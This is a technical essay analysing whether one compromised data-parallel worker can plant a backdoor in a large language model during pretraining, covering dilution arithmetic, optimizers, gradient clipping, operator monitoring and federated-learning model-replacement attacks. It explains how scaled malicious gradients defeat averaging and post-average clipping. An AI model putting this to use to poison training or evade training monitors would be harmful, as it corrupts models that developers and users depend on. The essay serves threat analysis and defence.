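# Can one data-parallel worker among thousands implant a lasting backdoor?

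## How thousands of workers train one model, and what a backdoor is

Data-parallel training is the standard way to train one large neural network on many machines. Each worker, which may be a single chip or more than a thousand chips working together, holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. At every step, the workers average their results so that all the copies stay identical. N is the number of workers.

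A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is in its input. Under plain averaging, someone who controls one of N workers supplies 1/N of each update. Whether that is enough to plant a backdoor, and whether the backdoor lasts through the rest of training, depends on how the averaging works, what happens to the average afterwards, and how large N is in real runs.

### One training step

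A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next word or word fragment (the loss), and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving the weights slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

In synchronous data-parallel training, one step runs like this:

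1. Every worker starts from the same weights $w$.
2. Worker $i$ takes its share of the batch, say $b$ sequences of text, and computes its own gradient, $g_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(w; x_{ij})$.
3. The workers combine their gradients over the network, and each ends up holding the averaged gradient, $\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$.
4. The optimizer, a fixed rule that is the same on every copy, turns $\bar g$ into a change to the weights.

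The operation in the third item is an all-reduce, in which every machine contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum (or the mean) of all the lists. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, with one all-reduce of the gradients per optimizer step. "Synchronous" means that no machine continues until every gradient has arrived.

Most research on malicious workers instead assumes a central server that collects the workers' results and sends back new weights. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes training this way, and its workers return updated weights where workers in a modern run would send gradients. For a single plain gradient step the two are equivalent, because the average of the updated weights is the old weights minus the averaged gradient times the step size. In practice, though, a server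 receives N separate submissions and can compare them, while an ordinary all-reduce adds the gradients up as they travel, so no machine needs to hold all N separately. Robust aggregation rules, which discard or down-weight outlying gradients, need that comparison.

### Noise, clipping and the optimizer

Honest workers never send identical gradients, because they process different text. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) treats each honest gradient as an unbiased estimate of the true one, which means it is correct on average but off by a random amount at any step. In the paper's toy example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the same weight. The mean is 0.1, so one honest worker has the wrong sign. This scatter is called gradient noise, and its usual measure is the standard deviation σ of each gradient entry across workers. σ is inversely proportional to the square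 root of the number of independent sequences each worker averages, so averaging 16 sequences gives a quarter of the noise of using one.

The theory generally assumes that all honest gradients come from the same distribution, but real data loaders only approximate this. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) worried that long documents were spreading across consecutive batches and making some slices of a batch unlike the others. At each step, they measured the gap between the worst slice's loss and the mean loss. Adding a buffer that mixes documents at random cut the gap by a factor of 4.23, although the data mix changed at the same time, so the comparison is not clean. In their smaller experiments, the gap correlated strongly with instability in the length of the gradient. An honest worker's gradients can therefore look unusual for a few steps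 just because of the documents it received.

Clipping caps the length, or norm, of a gradient. The norm $\|g\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it exceeds a limit $c$, the training code multiplies the whole gradient by $c/\|g\|$, which shortens it without changing its direction. The software of Fan and colleagues computes one global norm for the whole model, leaving out the duplicates on other replicas, so the cap applies to the average and limits the workers' combined effect. Capping each worker's gradient before averaging would restrain an individual worker, but that is a separate design choice. A typical limit is 1.0, the value used in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), whose models include one with 120 billion parameters.

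After clipping comes the optimizer. The most common one is Adam, usually in a variant named AdamW that also pulls every weight slightly towards zero. For each weight, Adam keeps a running mean $u$ of recent gradient entries and a running mean $v$ of their squares:

$$u \leftarrow \beta_1 u + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^{\,2}$$

It then moves the weight by $-\eta\, u/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This version omits a small correction for the earliest steps. If every gradient entry for some weight became ten times larger and stayed that way, $u$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both grow tenfold and the step would hardly change. Adam's step depends on how consistently the entries point one way, relative to their usual size. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026)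 gives the settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, which correspond to memories of roughly 10 and 20 steps (calculated here as $1/(1-\beta)$).

Some recent runs use Muon in place of Adam for part of the model. Muon is an optimizer that transforms the running mean of each weight matrix's gradients as a whole. Sirovatka and colleagues used it to train the hidden layers of their model and kept AdamW for the embedding and output layers. Both optimizers act after the workers' contributions have been averaged, so they don't change dilution, the scaling of one worker's contribution by 1/N.

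### Backdoor, trigger, attack success rate

Baruch and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with a program that reads handwritten digits correctly, except that it reads any image with a small square in the top-left corner as a "4". To measure the attack success rate, or ASR, a tester adds this square, called the trigger, to test images and measures the share that the program reads as "4". The tester should leave out images that really show a 4, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor. If the program reads 950 of 1,000 remaining images as "4", the ASR is 95%.

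That figure means little unless we also know the accuracy on images without the square. A broken program that answers "4" to everything has an ASR of 100%, even though it has no backdoor in any useful sense.

In a language model, the trigger is a piece of text, such as a rare phrase, and the behaviour can be anything the model can write. This makes success less precise to measure. Experimenters have to decide which outputs count as the implanted behaviour, so success rates from experiments with different behaviours are only roughly comparable.

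A backdoor also has a different aim from sabotage. An attacker who merely stops the model from learning gains little, as Baruch and colleagues point out, and the operator will see the damage and look for the cause. A good backdoor leaves the loss curve and ordinary test scores nearly unchanged. Later training steps may gradually erase whatever the attacker plants, so the relevant success rate is the one in the model people eventually use.

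### What the attacker controls

The attacker considered here controls everything one worker sends, for part or all of the run, and nothing else. Baruch and colleagues place the interference between a worker's computation and its reply to the server, and note that an attacker can interfere there by taking over the devices or only the network link. Either way, the attacker can replace the worker's gradient with any list of numbers, including a gradient computed correctly on doctored text or a list that corresponds to no text.

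Computer scientists call a worker Byzantine if it may send any values at all, through fault or malice. Such faults do occur. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption, in which hardware returns wrong numbers without raising an error.

The attacker here is considerably weaker than the one assumed in much of the theory. Xie and colleagues allow any number of Byzantine workers below half the total. Those workers can collude, change places with honest workers from step to step, and see every honest gradient before choosing their own. A single malicious worker (m = 1, where m is the number of malicious workers) has none of these advantages. It knows the current weights, which every worker needs, and its own share of the data. In a plain all-reduce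 it also receives the averaged gradient and can subtract its own part to recover the mean of everyone else's, but only after it has sent its contribution for that step.

The compromised worker cannot change the data on other workers, the clipping limit, the learning rate, the optimizer's code, the saved copies of the model or any of post-training. Someone who could change those would have much easier ways to implant a backdoor. Many runs complicate this division by sharding the weights and the optimizer's memory, so that each machine maintains part of the model for the others.

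### How many workers a real run has

A cluster with thousands of accelerators often has far fewer workers than that, because one copy of a very large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split each copy in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides individual weight matrices among GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts successive blocks of layers on different GPUs. The number of GPUs is the number of copies times the number of tensor slices times the number of pipeline stages. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) gives an example in which each copy has four pipeline stages of four tensor slices each. Each copy takes up 16 GPUs, so a 32-GPU cluster holds two copies (N = 2).

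The best-documented large case is Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, now a couple of years old. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs and split each copy of the model into eight tensor slices and 16 pipeline stages, which made 128 workers of 128 GPUs each. Each worker processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) per step, for a total batch of about 16 million tokens. Meta had started with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the size twice, the second time after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also lists a layout with half as many GPUs, where 64 workers processed 32 sequences each.

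SK Telecom's A.X K1, a model of 519 billion parameters, used a similar layout on a smaller cluster. Training began on 1,024 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages and no tensor slicing, which makes 64 workers. After several days SK Telecom expanded the run to 1,536 GPUs, or 96 workers, and raised the batch from 16,384 to 18,432 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each worker's load fell from 256 sequences per batch to 192 (calculated from the reported layout).

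Other current runs instead use fully sharded data parallelism. It also spreads the weights over many GPUs, but each GPU fetches the weights it needs just before using them and processes its own sequences from start to finish. Every GPU is therefore a worker when workers are counted by shares of data. Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, in roughly this way on 2,048 GPUs. Their batch had 12,288 sequences, or six per GPU, and later 16,384, or eight per GPU. In a speed test of a two-trillion-parameter model, Fan and colleagues used 12,288 GPUs with a single sequence of about 8,000 tokens on each. The test measured throughput, so it shows only that such a layout runs.

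| Run and stage | GPUs | GPUs per worker | Workers (N) | Sequences per worker per step | One worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, main layout (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | 128 | 128 | 16 | 0.78% |
| Llama 3 405B, longest sequences (same source) | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 | 16 | 12.5% |
| A.X K1, after expansion (SK Telecom) | 1,536 | 16 | 96 | 192 | 1.0% |
| Trinity Large, larger batch (Sirovatka and colleagues) | 2,048 | 1 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.05% |
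| Two-trillion-parameter speed test (Fan and colleagues) | 12,288 | 1 | 12,288 | 1 | 0.008% |

The shares in the last column are arithmetic, 1/N, and so are the worker counts outside the Llama 3 rows.

Late in pretraining, Meta trained Llama 3 to handle inputs of 131,072 tokens. At that length, Meta also split each sequence over 16 sets of GPUs, which left only eight workers, each contributing an eighth of the update. The 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus went from 64 workers at a sequence length of about 8,000 tokens to eight at about 64,000, based on the figures in *Apertus* (2025). N can therefore change by a factor of ten or more during one model's training, and it tends to be smallest towards the end. Small runs have few workers at any sequence length. The 120-billion-parameter model of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained on 64 GPUs in four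 tensor slices and eight pipeline stages, which by my arithmetic leaves two workers.

An attacker needs more hardware to control a larger share of the update, since a worker with an eighth of it has 2,048 GPUs. Even in the main Llama 3 layout, a worker spans 16 servers of eight GPUs. An attacker with one of those servers would hold roughly one pipeline stage, and so a 1/128 share of the gradient for about a sixteenth of the layers. On Trinity Large, a single GPU is enough for a 1/2,048 share of the gradient. Assuming that the attacker controls one whole worker is therefore modest for some runs and very generous for others.

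The worked examples from here on use the round figure N = 1,000. This dilutes each worker's contribution about eight times as much as the main Llama 3 layout did, and about half as much as Trinity Large did.

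## How much one worker's gradient moves the averaged update

One worker among a thousand supplies 0.1% of the averaged gradient. Much of the average's movement at any single step is gradient noise, so the malicious push is best judged against the noise left in the average. Ratios below that are not attributed to a named paper are our own calculations from the definition of the average.

### One weight, one step

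Take a single weight and suppose that the honest gradients for it scatter independently around the true value with standard deviation σ. A malicious worker computes its gradient honestly, then adds zσ. After averaging, the shift is zσ/N. The honest noise shrinks too, but more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel: the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√N. The ratio is

$$\frac{z\sigma/N}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{N}}$$

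With N = 1,000 and z = 1, the push is 0.001σ against noise of 0.032σ, or about 3%.

A shift of one standard deviation would not look odd. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about a third of honest workers are further than that from the mean on any given weight. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on small image classifiers. For one with 62,006 weights, the noise from batch to batch passed a normality test on about two-thirds of the weights, and none of them showed the heavy tails that some earlier work had claimed. So σ is a reasonable measure of how unusual a shift is for most weights, at least in a model of that kind.

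For the runs described earlier, z = 1 gives:

| Run | N | Shift of the average | Noise in the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, longest sequences | 8 | 0.125σ | 0.354σ | 35% |
| A.X K1, after expansion | 96 | 0.0104σ | 0.102σ | 10% |
| Llama 3 405B, main layout | 128 | 0.0078σ | 0.088σ | 8.8% |
| Round figure used here | 1,000 | 0.001σ | 0.032σ | 3.2% |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 | 0.0005σ | 0.022σ | 2.2% |
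| Two-trillion-parameter speed test | 12,288 | 0.00008σ | 0.009σ | 0.9% |

Only the last column can be compared between rows, because σ depends on how much text each worker averages. From the top row to the bottom, a worker's share of the gradient falls by a factor of about 1,500, but the ratio falls by a factor of only 39. Splitting the same batch among more workers gives each one less text and therefore a noisier gradient, so a shift of one standard deviation becomes larger in absolute terms. As a result, quadrupling the number of workers only halves the push.

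If m workers add the same shift, the ratio of shift to noise in the average becomes mz/√N. Baruch and colleagues describe a case under plain averaging where 24% of the workers shift every parameter by 1.5σ, which moves the average by 0.36σ. With their 51 workers, that is about two and a half times the noise in the average, but their digit classifier lost little accuracy. In their harder task, classifying small photographs, shifting the average by only 0.2σ cut accuracy by 28%. The ratio on one weight is evidently a poor guide to the effect on the model, which depends on the task and on how the shifts in different weights combine.

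### Many weights pushed together

A backdoor normally depends on many weights. Let $h$ be the gradient of the loss for the hidden behaviour on triggered text. A small change in the weights, $\Delta w$, changes that loss by about $h\cdot\Delta w$, so only the component of $\Delta w$ along $h$ matters. The attacker can match the sign of the shift to $h$ in every coordinate, while the noise from honest workers is not systematically aligned with $h$.

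Suppose the worker shifts d coordinates by zσ each. By Pythagoras the whole shift has length zσ√d, and the average moves zσ√d/N in the chosen direction. If the honest noise is independent and equally large in every coordinate, its component along any one direction is still only σ/√N. The ratio along that direction is therefore

$$\frac{z\sigma\sqrt{d}/N}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = z\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

With N = 1,000 and z = 1, the push equals the noise in the push's direction once it covers 1,000 coordinates. With a million coordinates, it is 32 times as large as that noise. The push is still only 3% of the noise on each weight and in total length. The ratio is higher in the push's direction because the noise spreads over d perpendicular directions, while the push lies entirely in one.

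The factor reaches √d, the best case for the attacker, only when every entry of $h$ is equally large. For a general $h$ the factor is $\sum|h_j|/\sqrt{\sum h_j^2}$, which lies between 1 and √d. If the backdoor depended about equally on 10,000 weights out of a billion and hardly at all on the others, the factor would be about 100 and the ratio at N = 1,000 would be about 3z.

A more serious problem is that real gradient noise is neither independent nor equal across coordinates. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column of error signals multiplied by a row of inputs, so the entry in row i and column j is $\delta_i x_j$. Entries in the same row or column therefore share a factor. If a worker draws a lot of French legal text, many of its entries will deviate from their expected values in a correlated way. Noise from honest workers can therefore also add up along some directions,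 which reduces the attacker's advantage along those directions.

An effective number of coordinates captures this. For a direction $u$ of length one, let

$$d_{\text{eff}}(u) = \frac{\text{total variance of an honest gradient}}{\text{its variance along } u}$$

For a push of the same overall length as before, the ratio is z√(d_eff/N). Equal, independent noise gives d_eff = d. If a direction carries a tenth of all the variance, its d_eff is 10 regardless of the model's size, and the ratio at N = 1,000 drops to 0.1z.

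Several groups have measured how unevenly the noise is spread across directions, mostly on small image networks. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, found that the noise occupied only 0.3% to 2% of the available directions, with nearly the same pattern 20%, 40% and 100% of the way through training. On a ten-class image task, *DOME* (2025) reports about as many very large variances as there are classes, then a broader group of outliers and a flat bulk of small values. This suggests that much of the noise reflects which kinds of example happened to be in the batch.

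Xie, Tang and colleagues ranked the directions by variance and found that the variance falls off roughly as a power of the rank, $k^{-1.3}$ for the 62,006-weight classifier. If that law held for every direction, the noisiest one would carry about 26% of the variance, and its d_eff would be about 4. At N = 1,000 the ratio there would be 0.06z, compared with 7.9z from the equal-noise formula. In the 10,000th direction, d_eff would be about 600,000 and the ratio about 25z. These last figures extrapolate far beyond the leading directions, where the fit is best supported, but they do show that the effective d depends on the direction of the push. It is tiny along the noisy directions and can exceed d along those where honest workers hardly disagree.

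Which case applies to a backdoor depends on the direction of $h$, which none of these papers measures. Text containing a trigger is still mostly ordinary text, so a good part of $h$ probably lies in the noisy directions. Confining the push to less noisy directions would help it stand out from the noise, but it might also change the triggered loss less. Such a push would also look abnormal to an operator who compared workers along those directions instead of weight by weight.

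The evidence on language models is thinner and less direct. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that gradients during fine-tuning of pretrained language models lie mostly in a subspace of a few principal components. It studied whole gradients, and did not cover pretraining. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) followed a 51-million-parameter language model through training with AdamW, using the path of the weights instead of the raw gradients. In all four runs two directions dominated, and the variances of the remaining noise were hundreds of times more uneven than they would be if the noise were equal in all directions. Both results agree with the image work that the noise is far from equal. Neither gives a value for d_eff between workers in a frontier run, and Xie, Tang and colleagues leave large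 Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to future work. The formula's answer would therefore be unreliable if d were simply set to a billion or a trillion.

### What Adam does to a small push

So far this section has measured one worker's effect on the averaged gradient. The optimizer then turns that average into a change in the model's weights, and Adam divides each entry by its recent size.

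Suppose the worker adds the same amount $a$ to one weight's gradient at every step, while the honest entries average zero with standard deviation $s$. The averaged entry then has mean $a/N$ and mean square of about $(a/N)^2 + s^2/N$. Adam's running mean settles near the first and its running mean of squares near the second. Ignoring ε for now and writing $z = a/s$, the push moves the weight at each step by about

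$$\eta\,\frac{a/N}{\sqrt{(a/N)^2 + s^2/N}} = \eta\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+N}}$$

When z is small compared with √N, the worker shifts the update by z/√N of the learning rate, or 3.2% for N = 1,000 and z = 1. Adam rescales this shift without changing its relative size.

With β₁ = 0.9, pure noise that is independent from step to step would give Adam updates with a typical size of √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23 learning rates, so a push of 3.2% of the learning rate is 14% of the noise. *AdaMuon* (2025) puts the typical size of Adam's real updates at about 0.2, which suggests, without proving it, that noise accounts for most of an ordinary weight's movement in one step. The increase from 3% to 14% comes from Adam's running mean, which cancels part of the honest workers' noise over roughly ten steps but leaves a steady push intact. This cancellation matters much more over thousands of steps.

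At the other extreme, honest workers send very little for some weights, so $s$ is small and even a modest $a$ gives a large $z$. With $N$ = 1,000, the push reaches 71% of the learning rate when $z$ is about 32 and 95% when $z$ is 100. It never exceeds 100%, because a larger entry also raises the divisor.

If the honest workers send exactly zero, N almost drops out of the formula. The averaged entry is $a/N$, Adam's divisor is $|a|/N + \epsilon$, and the step is

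$$\eta\,\frac{a/N}{|a|/N+\epsilon}$$

which is close to a full learning rate whenever $|a|$ is well above Nε. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, used ε = 10⁻⁸ in their AdamW runs. With that value and N = 1,000, the changeover comes at an entry of 10⁻⁵. Clipping the averaged gradient doesn't alter the argument much, since Adam divides most of the rescaling out again.

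Exact zeros do occur in the input embedding, the table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A row receives a gradient only from text that contains its token. If no honest worker sees the token during some stretch of training, the malicious worker is the only source of gradient for that row, and the 1/N largely cancels. This is a derivation from the formulas and not an experimental result, and it applies narrowly:

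- A batch of 16 million tokens leaves few rows untouched, so the case mainly concerns very rare or reserved tokens.
- The output layer behaves differently. At every position the model assigns some probability to every token, so honest workers constantly send small gradients for all the output weights.
- Some models use one table for both input and output. They have no empty rows.

Even in the favourable case, the attacker controls only how the model represents one token at its input. The later layers determine what the model does with that representation, and in those layers the other workers' gradients still dilute the attacker's.

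### What Muon changes

Muon acts on whole matrices instead of single entries. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. Muon takes the running mean of the gradient and makes all these strengths roughly equal, which *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes as removing the singular values and keeping only the directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that used Muon in pretraining. The embedding case above still applies under Muon, because embeddings normally stay on AdamW (*MeqMuon*, 2026).

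Equalizing the strengths has two opposite effects on a small push, both of which follow from the definition, and one of them helps the attacker. For example, if a two-by-two gradient has 10 and −0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon turns it into a step proportional to 1 and −1. If the malicious worker's diluted contribution adds 0.02 to the second entry, the gradient becomes 10 and 0.01, and the step becomes proportional to 1 and 1. A push 0.2% as large as the gradient has therefore reversed half of the update. Real matrices are usually less sensitive, because noise from honest workers strengthens many of the weak patterns, and the fast approximation that Muon uses in practice may not raise the very weakest ones to full strength.

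But Muon also limits how much any single pattern can contribute to a step. In a square matrix with 8,192 rows, it produces up to 8,192 patterns of about equal strength, so one pattern can make up at most about 1/√8,192, or 1.1%, of the length of that matrix's step. An attacker gains nothing by pushing harder along the same pattern. Spreading the push over many patterns gets around the cap, but brings back something like the ordinary dilution. Adam has no such cap, and a coordinated push could in principle dominate its step for the whole matrix.

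Malinovsky and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW by training a 38-million-parameter language model for 1,200 steps on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories. Each step used messages from nine workers, two of which were malicious in some runs and honest in the others. In the more damaging of the two strong attacks, both malicious workers sent the honest mean shifted against its own sign by 3√7 (about 7.9) standard deviations in every coordinate. This raised the loss by an average of 0.033 with Muon and 0.039 with AdamW over five runs, a difference they call small and uncertain. Muon reached a clearly lower loss than AdamW both with and without the attack.

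Even that small difference may not come from the optimizer alone, because the Muon workers sent running means of their gradients while the AdamW workers sent raw ones. In a cleaner comparison on an image classifier, Malinovsky and colleagues started from the same partly trained models and continued training with either Muon or a simpler rule that only rescales each block of weights to a fixed length. Muon lost 0.8 percentage points less accuracy under the directional attack, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.9. When the malicious workers sent the honest mean reversed and multiplied by five, Muon lost 1.9 points less, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.3. Equalizing the strengths seems to help a little against these attacks. In a second image model, Muon's advantage over AdamW was larger, at 5.6 and 8.4 points, but the workers again sent running means under Muon and raw gradients under AdamW,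 so the optimizer may not account for all of it.

None of these comparisons tests dilution directly, because the operator combined the messages with a geometric median, a robust aggregation rule, rather than a plain average. A few of the paper's image runs come close to plain averaging. When five of 25 workers sent the honest mean with its sign reversed, the average kept its direction but shrank to 0.6 of its length, and optimizers that ignore overall scale, such as Muon, tolerated this. In a separate test, five malicious workers alongside 20 honest ones changed the average's direction by shifting every coordinate by about 4.5σ, and the Muon-trained classifier ended at 19.4% accuracy, compared with about 88% without an attack. By the formulas above, those five workers moved the average by 0.9σ, or four to five times its own noise. A single worker at N = 1,000 would have to shift its gradient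 by about 900σ to move the average that far, which is far more than any honest worker sends.

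## Oversized gradients and the limits on their length

Plain averaging does not limit what a worker can send, so any attacker willing to send an abnormal gradient can make a shift of 900σ. A worker that multiplies its contribution by N cancels the division by N, so dilution no longer protects the model. Protection then depends on whether the gradient's length is limited, and whether the limit applies before or after averaging.

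### One worker against a linear rule

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every linear aggregation rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each worker's gradient by a fixed, non-zero weight λ and adds up the results. Suppose worker N is malicious and wants the outcome to be some vector U. It sends

$$g_N = \frac{1}{\lambda_N}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lambda_i\, g_i\Big)$$

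and the sum comes out as exactly U. For the plain average every λ is 1/N, so the worker sends N times U, minus the sum of all the honest gradients. Different weights don't help unless the malicious worker's weight is zero, and to set it to zero the operator has to know which worker is malicious.

The formula requires knowing the honest gradients in advance, and Blanchard and colleagues assume their attacker does. The worker considered here does not get them in time, but it can do nearly as well without them. If it sends N times U, the average becomes U plus almost all of the honest average. That may even be better for a backdoor, because the honest part keeps the model learning normally.

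Suppose the honest average has a norm of 0.5 and N = 1,000. To contribute an equal length to the average, the malicious worker must send a gradient with a norm of about 500. Each honest gradient is longer than 0.5 because it contains noise that mostly cancels in the average. Averaging shortens independent noise by a factor of √N, about 32, so a typical honest gradient can have a norm of at most about 16. The malicious gradient is therefore at least about 32 times as long, and an operator who logged each worker's norm would see it immediately.

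### Clipping before or after averaging

If the system clips each worker's gradient to a maximum length c before averaging, one worker can contribute at most c/N to the average. If noise makes up nearly all of the honest gradients in the example, c has to be about 16 to leave them intact, and one worker can contribute 0.016, or 3.2% of the honest average's length. This is 1/√N, the same ratio as for a shift of one standard deviation on a single weight. With hardly any noise, c could be 0.5, and the malicious share would fall to 0.1%. A much lower limit would not reduce the share further, because it would also shorten the honest gradients.

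Someone other than the worker has to enforce this limit, because in an ordinary all-reduce each worker would clip its own gradient before sending it, and a malicious worker could skip that step.

The usual clip comes after averaging and does much less to limit a single worker. The table below continues the example with figures calculated for a limit of 1.0, assuming that the malicious gradient is perpendicular to the honest average.

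| Norm the worker sends | Norm of the average before clipping | Malicious part after clipping | Honest part after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 866 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 5.02 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Clipping has no effect until the norm of the malicious worker's gradient exceeds 866, by which point that worker already contributes more to the update than the other 999 combined. Above 866, clipping scales down the honest and malicious parts of the update by the same factor. As the malicious gradient grows, the step stays within the limit but points increasingly in the malicious worker's direction, and the honest workers' progress on that step shrinks toward zero.

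The optimizer also limits how far one captured step can move a weight. If an entry of the averaged gradient is far larger than all the recent ones for that weight, the Adam settings of A.X K1 add 0.1 of the entry to the running mean and 0.05 of its square to the running mean of squares. The weight then moves by 0.1/√0.05, or about 0.45 learning rates, regardless of the entry's size. As the entry decays from both running means over the following steps, the total movement reaches about 5.8 learning rates. If the averaged gradient normally has a norm of 0.5, gradients are clipped to a norm of 1.0, and both the honest and the malicious entries are spread evenly over the weights, the captured step's entries are only twice the usual size. The total movement is then just under 2 learning rates.

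That is a small movement for one weight, but moving billions of weights in a coordinated way could still affect the model's behaviour, and these formulas don't show by how much. They do show that an attacker who had privately trained a backdoored copy of the model could not install it by sending one huge gradient that points from the current weights to the copy, because Adam would largely preserve the sign of each change and discard its size.

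### What large runs report

Published accounts of recent runs mostly describe the single clip at 1.0. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on an openly documented training run, also describes a rule for spikes, under which the software skips five optimizer steps if the norm before clipping exceeds 5. Once training had settled, the clip acted on only 0.16% of steps, never on two in a row. The skip rule fired twice, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88. In the worked example, this rule would block a single worker's gradient if its norm were above about 5,000. With a gradient just below that limit, the malicious part would still make up nearly the whole clipped step.

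An attacker who triggered clipping often would stand out. At the 0.16% rate, clipping happens about once in 600 steps without an attack. The rate was higher for the 375-billion-parameter flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), where the same limit took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second. A few extra clipped steps would be hard to spot in that run, but hundreds in a row would be noticeable.

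A single large gradient norm is weak evidence of an attack, because honest training also produces large norms. In *CAST* (2026), which compares clipping methods for language-model pretraining, a run using ZClip reached an isolated norm of 918.79 before clipping, with no attacker present. The same run had 75 spikes above twice the recent median in 4,500 steps. A normal norm does not guarantee that training is going well, either. In *K2-Horizon*, the gradient norm gave little warning of a loss spike in the steps before it.

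When the loss jumps, operators look at the shape of the jump and at the data. *K2-V2* (2025) flags jumps with a z-score above 5. In its examples, the operators trained through a narrow spike but returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. A rollback would also erase whatever a malicious worker had added since the checkpoint. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with very little variety, such as one token repeated over the whole input. The remedy was to remove samples with fewer than 82 distinct tokens. Filtering the data this way would not affect a worker that invents its gradient without using any text.

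Checks for faulty hardware are more relevant, since a chip that returns wrong numbers can look the same from outside as a worker that sends them on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) notes that one machine's silent errors spread to the others when they exchange results, making the source hard to find. ByteDance runs standard workloads with known results on individual machines and replays training across groups of machines to reproduce a fault. To save time, it may remove a whole pipeline group, eight machines in a 9,600-GPU job, when only one or two are faulty.

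*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums from each device. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps for this reason while training Gemini 2.5, and 6% of the replays revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps. An oversized gradient might well trigger a replay. But a malicious worker could repeat the same false result, and then only a second machine processing the same data would expose it.

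### Single attackers in federated learning

The best-known experiments with a lone attacker come from federated learning and are at least five years old. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a set of participants, such as phones. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a while and returns the change, and the server averages the changes.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, turned the multiplication trick into a backdoor attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model X, starting from the current model G, and wants the server to end up with X. The server multiplies each participant's change by η/n, where n is the total number of participants and η is a scaling factor, so the attacker submits

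$$\frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) + G$$

The server's scaling cancels the factor n/η, so the new model is X plus the honest participants' changes, which largely cancel one another once the model is close to convergence. The factor n/η was about 100 in both of the paper's tasks.

The first task was to classify small photographs with a network of 2.7 million weights. In each round, the server picked ten of the 100 participants at random. The backdoor made the model label cars with some unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts with a network of 10 million weights, using 100 of about 83,000 participants per round. The backdoor made the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word.

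One attacker, acting in one round, immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% with no loss on the main task. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually as honest training continued. Poisoned data without the multiplication did not introduce the backdoor in a single round.

The multiplication still made a large difference when attackers participated repeatedly. In the image task, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned data. In word prediction, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the participants, about eight people, reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper is inconsistent about how many participants a data poisoner would need, giving 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results.

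Bagdasaryan and colleagues also remark that plain data poisoning immediately breaks distributed learning with synchronized steps. This doesn't directly answer the question for data-parallel training, because the scheme they describe applies each participant's update directly to the shared model instead of averaging over N workers.

An obvious defence is to limit the length of each update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using handwritten digits from 3,383 writers. In each round 30 participants trained a small network, and the attacker tried to make it classify certain writers' sevens as ones. The attacker knew the limit and kept its multiplied update just within it.

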